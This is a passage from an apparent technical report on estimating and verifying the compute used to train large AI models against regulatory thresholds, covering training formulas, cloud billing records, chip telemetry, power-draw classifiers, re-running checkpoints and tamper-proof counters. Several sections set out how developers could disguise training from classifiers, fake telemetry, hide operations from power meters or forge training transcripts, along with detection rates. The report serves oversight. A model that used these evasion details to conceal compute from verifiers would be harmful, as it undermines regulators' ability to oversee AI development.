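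The extra cost of attention matters more when the text is long relative to the model's width, w, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. A typical layer has about 12w² weights and so needs about 24w² operations per token in the forward pass. Looking back over a text of s tokens adds about 2sw operations per token on average. The extra cost is therefore about s/(12w) of the cost that the formula includes.

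For a model with a width of 16,000, which is about that of Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds about 4% to the simple formula's total when the training texts are 8,000 tokens long and 68% when they are 131,000 tokens long. According to Erben and colleagues, about 5% of Llama's training used the longer texts and most of the rest used the shorter ones, so attention added roughly 7% overall. That is close to the gap between their simple and detailed totals. If a developer trained the same model entirely on the longer texts, the simple formula would miss about 40% of the true total. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula when training mainly uses texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

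The Commission says in a footnote that the simple formula is safe if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. This seems to be a slip, because by that test a model with a billion parameters would pass even with texts of a billion tokens. The comparison makes sense if "number of parameters" is read as the model's width.

### Sparse models

For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active weights. Using all the weights can overstate the total many times over. A hypothetical model with 600 billion weights, of which 40 billion are active, might train on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the active weights, which is below the EU threshold, but 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all the weights, which is above it.

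The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every weight is active. A developer of a sparse model has to follow the Commission's more general instruction to multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass. The hardware method is the same for dense and sparse models.

### Shared chips, failures and missing logs

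Developers sometimes run two jobs on the same chip, such as training one model while another answers users' questions. Erben and colleagues say monitoring software can't split the chip's utilisation between the jobs. If the jobs also use different number formats, there is no single correct peak speed. They advise using the peak speed of the smallest format, which is the fastest, and accepting that the total will probably be too high. They expect chip sharing to be rare in frontier training because it makes memory hard to manage. A developer that wants an accurate count can give the training run its own machines, though the extra communication between machines may slow the work down.

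Hardware failures are frequent in large clusters but matter little. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only 1%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a failure happens about every 30 minutes. Record-keeping is a bigger problem, because the log of every chip over several months is too long for anyone to read. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips in use, the utilisation and the total running time.

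That is sensible for a routine filing, but averages also hide gaps. If the logs for five days of the 68-day run were missing and the developer totalled only the rest, the result would be about 7% too low. The total could also leave out a second cluster that joined the run for a week. A verifier can catch these gaps by comparing the tokens processed with the chip-hours logged, which should rise together, or by asking for the full logs of a few days chosen at random.

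A developer can account for downtime by leaving idle hours out of L, or by including them in L and letting them lower the average for U. A developer who leaves them out of L but still uses the lower average for U subtracts the idle time twice.

### Operations performed and operations credited

The chips usually perform more operations than count under the rules, mainly because of activation recomputation. If a developer recomputes activations by repeating the entire forward pass, its chips perform eight operations per weight per token, but the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count only six of them.

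The two figures give two utilisation rates. In the Llama example, chips running at 40% of peak by credited operations would be running at 53% by operations performed if the developer had repeated every forward pass. Using 53% in the hardware formula gives a total of 5.1 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.8 × 10^25. Both totals correctly describe the same run. A verifier who reads the speed directly from the chips will get the higher total, and has to find out how much recomputation the software did before comparing it with a threshold.

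Crashes cause a smaller difference of the same kind. After a crash, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the steps since then. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't include the lost steps, but its general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving them out. Erben and colleagues add that drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets affect which operations a chip carries out, and conclude that both methods give only approximations.

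### How well the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on models in an Epoch AI database for which developers had published enough information to use both. The totals were close. They also cite a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, though some of the inputs were guesses.

A verifier shouldn't read too much into close agreement, because the methods are often not independent. The usual measure of utilisation in the industry is model FLOP utilisation. To calculate it, a developer multiplies the tokens processed per second by 6 · P and divides by the peak speed of the cluster, N · H. If that number then goes into the hardware formula as U, the chips cancel out:

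N · L · H · (6 · P · D / L) / (N · H) = 6 · P · D

If the utilisation figure is calculated from P and D, the hardware method depends on the same inputs as the model method, and the two totals will agree exactly even if the developer has lied about P or D. Agreement is evidence only when the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as counters on the chips or an estimate from power use.

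The Forum and Erben and colleagues disagree about which method is better. The Forum considers the model formula more precise and often preferable, and describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed. Taken literally, this description omits utilisation, so it gives an upper limit, like the bottom row of the table above. An upper limit is still useful for a first screening, because a run that could not have reached the threshold at peak speed needs no further work.

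Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. However, it combines all the chips' work into one total. The invented developer whose chips performed 1.64 × 10^25 operations could not derive the Commission's figure of 1.2 × 10^25 from that total without a record of what each job was for. The developer also cannot use this method for chips it has no access to, for instance when it buys synthetic data from another company's model. The model formula works phase by phase, so the developer can leave out the phases that a rule excludes. For a run near a threshold, a verifier would want both calculations, and a good explanation if they differed by much more than the sources of error allow.

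### The Commission's 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise totals can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. The developer must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

For a model reported at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a 30% error is 0.27 × 10^25, so the true total could be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25. The developer may have made an acceptable estimate and still have a model above the legal threshold of 10^25, because the AI Act's presumption depends on the compute used and not on the estimate. To be confident of staying below the threshold, a developer would have to report no more than 0.77 × 10^25. Only a reported figure above 1.43 × 10^25 would mean the model is certainly over it.

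Because the Commission measures the 30% margin against the reported figure and not the true one, a developer can overstate its compute by a larger percentage than it can understate it. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 is within the margin if its true total is between 0.63 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^25. The report would be 43% too high at the lower total and 23% too low at the higher one. Being stricter about understatement suits a regulator, though the Commission gives no sign of having intended this.

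Most of the errors described above fit within the 30% margin. Ignoring attention lowered Llama's total by about 6%, and failures made a difference of about 1%. A guess at utilisation can miss by more than the margin allows. If a developer assumes 40%, the margin covers true values from 28% to 52%, but the usual range is 20% to 60%. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, and a developer that did the same without measurements could hardly claim to be within 30%.

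After training, a developer with complete logs should be able to estimate the total with an error well below 30%. A verifier could reasonably ask any developer that reports between 0.77 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25 for a second, more precise estimate.

### Which records each method needs

The hardware method requires the developer to know the number and type of chips, the dates and hours they ran, the number format and the measured utilisation. The simple model formula requires the number of active weights and the number of tokens in each phase of training. The detailed version also requires the model's architecture, the lengths of the training texts and a diagram of how data moved between phases. Software called a FLOP profiler can count the operations in one pass if given the architecture.

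Erben and colleagues say developers may treat architecture and dataset size as trade secrets, because a competitor could learn from them how to build a similar model. Utilisation can also be confidential, but is usually less sensitive. The number of chips is the easiest to confirm, because the cloud provider knows it and some information about it is public.

Secrecy limits what a verifier can publish more than what it can see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. A compute verifier might likewise be able to state that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but not publish the parameter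 and token counts behind that statement, so other experts could not check the arithmetic.

### The accounts developers already keep

Few developers publish their training compute, and those that do rarely explain how they calculated it. But developers almost certainly know how much they use. Erben and colleagues argue that any major developer tracks its compute and efficiency carefully because of the money involved. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. Kaplan could hardly have said this unless the company had an estimate for each model.

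Anthropic has also published a sample of its internal accounts. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly disclose how they divide their compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported the first results. In a sample week, which Infobae dates to 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classed work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

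These are percentages of an undisclosed total, and they cover all research, including experiments that never became part of a model, so nobody could use them to work out the training compute of a Claude model. But to produce them, Anthropic had to sort a week's work by purpose, and a developer needs the same kind of sorting under the Commission's rule, for example to separate training from testing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor the figures.

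Financial accounts are less useful for this purpose. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which Epoch takes to be the cost of all Anthropic's research compute. Such a sum covers a year of runs and experiments, and converting it to FLOP would require knowing what the company paid for each type of chip.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much more detailed log. Developers would record every research job's chip-hours, chip type, time window, owner, code, datasets and links to any other jobs it started. They would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimate separately how much hardware stood idle. The log is meant to show how much compute goes into making AI more capable, so it counts hours rather than operations. To calculate a model's training compute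 from it, a verifier would also need each job's utilisation. The required fields for research jobs do not include the model being trained, so the verifier would have to identify the model from the code and the links between jobs, or persuade developers to add that field.

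## Estimating a run from cloud records, chip sensors and power use

The hardware formula uses four numbers, and so far the developer has supplied all of them. A verifier can get some of them elsewhere, without seeing the developer's code, data or model. The cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. The chips report their power draw and memory activity, and a separate meter can measure the electricity that reaches them.

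### Cloud records

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in enforcing rules against money laundering. They interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what records already exist.

| Record | Examples | Do providers keep it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
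| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Type of chip, hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| The job itself | Code, data, settings | No, by design | Does not apply |

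Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying these by the chips' peak speed gives the most operations the customer could have performed. For example, 13,000 H100 chips running at full speed for 90 days would perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold, using 16-bit numbers. A customer that rented fewer H100s over the same period can't have reached the threshold on that provider's machines using 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, about 6,500 chips would be enough.

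Heim and colleagues put the requirement much higher, at around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the hardware formula, such a run would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold in the same time at the same utilisation. A provider that screened only customers using at least 60,000 chips would miss some who could pass the threshold.

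Billing records give only an upper bound on a training run's compute, partly because the customer may not have used the whole cluster for that run. A customer who rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations. They might have trained one large model or ten small ones, run a chatbot, or left half of the machines idle.

Other records narrow the range. With readings from individual machines, the provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Machines training the same model have to exchange data, so traffic records help to show which ones worked together. Traffic in and out of the cluster can also reveal whether machines elsewhere took part. Even a measured count of operations is an upper bound, as Heim and colleagues point out, because the provider can't know that every operation contributed to the run. Cloud records are therefore better evidence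 that a customer stayed below a threshold than that it crossed one.

### Developers with close ties to the data centre

Billing records are good evidence because the customer can't change them and the provider has its own reasons to keep them accurate. Neither reason applies if the developer owns the data centre, because there may be no bill and the company that wants to stay below the threshold also writes the records.

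A close partnership raises a milder form of the same problem. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Google, which builds data centres for its own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial ties with Microsoft and Amazon. They warned that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both sides profit from fast progress. They suggested extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers.

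This is a serious limitation, because the developers with the largest runs are the most likely to own their machines or have a stake in the company that does. A verifier should treat cloud records for these developers as part of their own declarations and check them against readings from another source.

### Telling training from other work

An upper bound would be more useful if the verifier knew how much of the chips' time went to training. The rest might be inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, or work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulation. A classifier is software that sorts jobs into these classes. Heim and colleagues noted that earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in research settings, but warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

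Telemetry is the data a chip reports about its own state. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that recent Nvidia chips can give once a second without slowing down, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the chip. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers tried to disguise 421 of those as something else.

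A single reading is not enough to identify training. In a side test on an H100, 35% of 286 non-training jobs had a balance of arithmetic and memory traffic within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over about half a minute to determine first whether the work is AI, and then whether it is training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. To test it on disguises missing from its training data, Rahman and Tajdari left out each type in turn. It recognised 92% of these cases on average, but only 43% to 87% when the researchers had designed the disguise with access to an earlier version of the classifier. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it recognised every case.

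These are good results for such simple readings, but the errors would add up in a large cluster. The classifier raised false alarms in about 3% of the half-minute windows without training, so 100,000 chips serving a chatbot would produce about 3,000 false alarms every half minute. A practical monitor would have to combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm. This should work well for large runs, in which thousands of chips do similar work at the same time, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs that used several chips. However, Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with up to eight chips.

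Even a perfect classifier would not give the legal total. The Commission counts the operations a model performs to generate private training data, and on the chip this work is ordinary inference. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of the chip time used by the customer with 20,000 H100s as training. The maximum training compute falls from 1.5 × 10^26 operations to 9.2 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. Under a rule like the Commission's, the maximum stays below that threshold only if little of the other 40% went into generating training data for the model.

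The results also depend on nobody tampering with the readings. On rented machines, the cloud provider controls the system underneath the customer's software and can take readings from the chips itself. A developer that owns its machines controls the software that collects the readings, so it could send the verifier fake readings or ones recorded during an earlier, permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say preventing this would require protected hardware and signed readings.

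### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier could avoid relying on the developer's software by bringing its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI job. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

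Training is recognizable mainly by the step that updates the weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the arithmetic units do less work and power use dips. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier caught at least 99% of three of them without having seen the disguise before. It caught 48% to 88% of the fourth, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule that looked for the dip. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

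A different approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 while it was idle and while a small language model processed prompts and generated text. The resulting monitor needed no examples of training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is still uncertain.

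The monitor depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days. If the developer trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with known examples of training. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, which could have an innocent explanation.

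One meter on the cable into the building would be far easier to install and protect than a probe on every chip in a cluster of 100,000. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether one meter would be enough to detect training. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. The paper's method follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It needed only two readings a second and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

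The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found still failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small training tests, it also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The study's weakness is that all its power data came from a simulation, in which one main job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. A run that shared a site with larger jobs would presumably be harder to detect. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

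Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an external probe would require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They also cite research in which researchers recovered the design and even the weights of a neural network from similar signals, so developers have a legitimate reason to object to a probe that records in fine detail. A slow meter at the building's entrance should reveal much less.

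### From power to a FLOP total

These classifiers all identify the type of work but not its size. In September 2026, a researcher tested whether chip readings could also show the number of operations. The test machine had two Nvidia V100s, an old chip that developers once used for frontier training, connected by a fast direct link.

The jobs simulated language-model training by running real training software on random tokens, so the chips did the usual arithmetic but the models learned nothing useful. The researcher tried 91 configurations, with different model sizes, text lengths and batch sizes, and kept the 88 in which the chips were busy at least 80% of the time. Each of these ran ten times. Separate software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices the chips multiplied.

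The first estimator used power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips:

operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for traffic between chips − fixed overhead) / energy per operation

The researcher used a random two thirds of the configurations to calibrate the formula's constants, such as the energy per operation, then tested the formula on the remaining third. Repeating this 200 times with different random splits gave a median error of 15.1%. Leaving out the traffic between chips did not change the error, and using power alone reduced it to 12.9%. A small neural network that used all three signals and the length of the job had a median error of 10.4%.

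The result for power alone is the most useful for verification, because power is the easiest of the three signals to measure from outside. The experiment measured power with the chips' own sensors, through Nvidia's software, so it did not show that an external meter would work equally well.

All three medians are well within the 30% that the Commission allows, but a verifier checking one run near a threshold needs to know how large the error could be, not only the median. With three signals, many configurations were off by more than 20%. Deliberately altered workloads raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be just under the EU's threshold.

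### From two chips to 100,000

The finding most likely to hold in other settings is that power use tracks the number of operations fairly closely when the jobs are similar and the hardware is known, because every operation uses energy. The 10.4% figure probably won't hold in other settings.

Errors would probably not average out in a larger cluster, because the chips' errors would not be independent. In this experiment, the errors seem to have come mainly from differences between jobs, for example in text length or batch size. Every chip in a large run works on the same job, so an estimator that is 20% too low for one chip is likely to be about 20% too low for all 100,000.

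Large clusters also use energy in ways that two directly linked chips don't, because their chips exchange results through layers of network switches and draw power while they wait. Calibrating on a few machines would also miss faults that appear only at scale, like the network setting described earlier.

The test jobs were also less varied than real training. All of them imitated pre-training, whereas reinforcement learning includes long periods of generating text. Text generation is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed, so each operation probably takes more energy, and an estimator calibrated on pre-training would overestimate the number of operations. Activation recomputation would cause a similar error, because the meter also measures energy used for repeated calculations that the Commission doesn't count.

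Number format could instead make the estimate too low, since the V100 jobs all used 16-bit numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that each additional 8-bit operation on an A100 used 0.53 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 0.77 for a 16-bit one. If the same ratio held in a real run, an estimator calibrated on 16-bit training would miss almost a third of the operations in an 8-bit run.

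A verifier could reduce these errors by running its own jobs on each cluster to calibrate the estimator, at several sizes and in every number format the developer uses. That would take expensive chip time and the developer's cooperation. As a cheaper first step, publicly funded clusters could publish their power readings with records of what the machines were doing. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and has trained an open model called Apertus. Data from such a run would show whether the error stays near 10% at a larger scale.

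### Energy as a cross-check

Electricity use can also provide a rough check on a figure the developer has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the 68-day example run of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips would have used about 27 gigawatt-hours. That is 2.5 picojoules for each of the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations, including the energy used for cooling and everything else on the site.

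Now suppose a developer with the same cluster declares a run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. At the same efficiency, the run should have used about 6 gigawatt-hours. If the site's meter recorded 27, the verifier would ask what the other 21 were for. The developer might have a good explanation, such as serving customers, which the verifier could check against other records.

This calculation assumes that each chip draws a fixed amount of power, so it is another way of counting chip-hours and does little to measure utilisation. Its advantage is that the electricity company can supply the power figure. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring a site's supply requires that company's cooperation, and that a load of 10 megawatts is not distinctive enough to identify a building as an AI data centre. The check works best when the verifier already knows the site and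 which chips it contains.

More detailed power readings still leave a wide range of compute estimates. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25, as they varied the number format, the values being multiplied and where the chip stored them. Even with only 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values take less energy to multiply than others. The V100 estimator was much more accurate than this range would suggest, probably because its jobs all used the same format and similar data.

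Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much extra work a developer could hide from a perfect power meter, even if the verifier knew that the declared work had run in 16-bit format. In the worst case, the hidden operations could equal 116% of everything the chip could do in that format at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as 16-bit work. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the developer at once, which may not be possible in practice. However, Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a specific schedule that hid at least 41%.

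With a worst case of 41%, a power meter could not enforce a strict limit on its own. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the worst case to 5.9%, but only by tightly restricting the developer and letting the verifier re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it should take.

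## Checking a declared run without seeing the model

Power meters and billing records show roughly how much work a cluster did, but not which calculations it performed. Repeating the whole run would show this, but it would cost as much as the original and require the developer's code and data, which are trade secrets. Researchers have proposed four alternatives: re-running small samples on neutral machines, adding a tamper-proof counter to each accelerator, using the secure areas that some chips already have, and proving the calculation mathematically.

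Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, for a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. If the developer actually used 12 trillion tokens, the total was 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, and it should have notified the Commission. The verifier wants to confirm the model's size and the number of tokens without learning the weights, the training text or the model's design.

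Most of the methods rely on hashes, which are short strings of characters that software calculates from files. Any change to a file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer can therefore hand over a dataset's hash without revealing the contents, but can't later swap in a different dataset.

### Re-running samples of the job

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts proof-of-learning, an academic technique that lets a model's owner show that they trained it. The version for regulators has four steps.

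1. At random moments during training, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and hashes the copy. The developer stores the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load false weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It gives the verifier only the hashes of these.
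3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the developer loads the earlier checkpoint and the data that followed it into a neutral cluster, which both sides trust and which has no outside connection or permanent storage.
4. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats that stretch of training, and compares the result with the later checkpoint or with a chip's logged copy. It reports only a pass or a fail.

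The cluster can then calculate the total compute from the transcript. The verifier learns whether the run stayed below the threshold, while the weights, data and settings remain secret.

Suppose the example developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, one for every 10 billion tokens. Re-running 20 of the intervals would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the original compute. 1,000 H100s could do this in about five days at 40% utilisation. The saved weights alone would fill about 300 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

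Whether re-running 20 intervals is enough depends on how the developer distributed the extra 2 trillion tokens. If it spread them evenly, the declaration would be false for every interval, and one re-run might expose it. If it hid them all in a single interval, 20 random picks would have a 2% chance of finding it. Shavit notes that the developer may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to help the verifier choose which intervals to re-run. An interval with about 200 times the declared data would probably stand out.

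The developer could also train in secret first and present the resulting weights as the random starting point. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short number with a known program, so the verifier can regenerate them. Developers could also log a hash of the data and settings before training. This makes a transcript harder to forge, because nobody knows in advance what the weights will be when a chip copies them. It is less clear how to do this for reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist before training.

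None of this is a secure method yet. Other researchers have published attacks that defeat the original proof-of-learning check. A regulator's problem is harder than the one that check addresses, because the developer knows the true transcript and might spend more on forging another than the run itself cost. Shavit left a provably secure protocol to future work, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still lists how best to validate training by challenge and re-checking as an open question.

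Inspectors would also have to examine some chips in person to check that nobody had disabled the logging. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need about 3,800 of them, or 3.8%, running at full speed to complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If each chip logs its weights every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will hold at least one record, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.6% chance of providing evidence. Inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one chip with a record. That is about 770 inspections a year, whereas Shavit calculates that 60 would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. These odds apply to a run that reaches twice the limit, because only records made after the run passes the limit are incriminating.

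### Why honest re-runs do not match exactly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 101. Accelerators add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary from run to run, and different chip models group and round numbers differently. The results of two runs of the same code therefore grow further apart as training continues, even when nobody has cheated.

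Shavit's cluster accepts any result within a small distance of the checkpoint. If this distance is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, forged results can pass. Shavit suggests keeping a separate neutral cluster for each type of chip to reduce the problem.

Developers can also make training repeatable. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang fixed the order of the additions while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, and the results matched bit for bit. Training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Large runs often also split single layers across the chips in one machine, which requires the chips to communicate. The only repeatable settings they found for this communication cut its speed by 64% or 89%.

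Chips also make errors without warning, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. The example run would take about 6.3 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, so it would contain between 60 and 630 such errors. If they fell at random, between 6% and nearly half of the 1,000 intervals would fail an exact comparison. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to check again, but it doesn't prove cheating.

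The neutral cluster may be the hardest part to arrange. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how rival states could check each other, and call computing infrastructure that both would trust "a tall order". A national regulator has an easier task because it can require companies to use a cluster it supervises.

### Receipts that travel with the data

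*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding hardware to AI chips. In this design, called FlexHEG, each accelerator sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that handles all data going in and out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches how these processors could count the operations used to produce a model.

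Each chip's secure processor keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data its own chip now holds. At the start, the chip restarts to clear its memory, and the processor sets that chip's line to zero. As the chip works, the processor counts its operations using performance counters, instructions or power use, and adds them to that line. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches the whole log. The receiving processor copies any lines it lacks. If both logs have a line for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

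The table follows three chips, A, B and C. The last column shows what would happen if each chip kept a single total and added every total it received.

| Event | Log shown | A | B | C | Sum of log | Single total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A performs 2,000 operations | A's | 2,000 | – | – | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B's | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | 3,000 | 3,000 |
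| C receives A's result and performs 500 | C's | 2,000 | – | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| A receives the results of B and C | A's | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 7,500 |
| A performs 1,000 more | A's | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 8,500 |
| B receives A's new result | B's | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 11,500 |

The log correctly shows the 4,500 operations the chips performed. The single total reaches 11,500 because it counts the same work again each time a result comes back. Chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so this error would soon be enormous. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already send each other.

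When the developer exports the finished model, the secure processor signs a receipt. The receipt can include the full log or only a statement that the total was below a certain figure. The verifier checks the signature and never sees the code, data or weights.

The total on a receipt may not match the legal total. Like other readings from the chips, it includes activation recomputation. It can also miss work whose results a chip never sends. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating synthetic data as a possible example. If some chips produced only rejected samples and sent nothing on, the receipt would leave out their work.

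A developer could also disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the secure processors hash all data that enters the cluster. An auditor would then confirm either that people had produced the data or that its hash was already months old. The required wait would at least slow the developer down. Confirming that people produced the data involves the problem Erben and colleagues raised about identifying machine-written text.

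Nobody has built the FLOP counter, and the prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures power instead. As design goals, they suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases and 5% where regulations require it. They estimate that new chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work.

An add-on for existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, though they are arguing for a rival approach. The enclosure may take the longest. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under the main American standard for this kind of security. All four protect cryptographic hardware,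 and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out much more heat than those devices do.

### Attestation from existing chips

Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, already have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. As Ansari describes it, the factory builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware with a valid signature, and it can then sign a report on its own state for another processor to check.

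In a verifiable training run, the chips would sign a record of the software the developer loads at the start, and a temporary key would sign any code or data the developer loads later. The developer would give the auditor the signed records, the software and the data. The auditor would check that the software and data match the records, then calculate the compute from the model's size and the number of tokens. The firms Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such systems.

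In this simple version, the auditor sees almost everything. For more privacy, an agreed program could check the run inside the secure area and sign a certificate showing only that total compute was below the threshold. Someone would first have to write a program that does this reliably for the developer's code.

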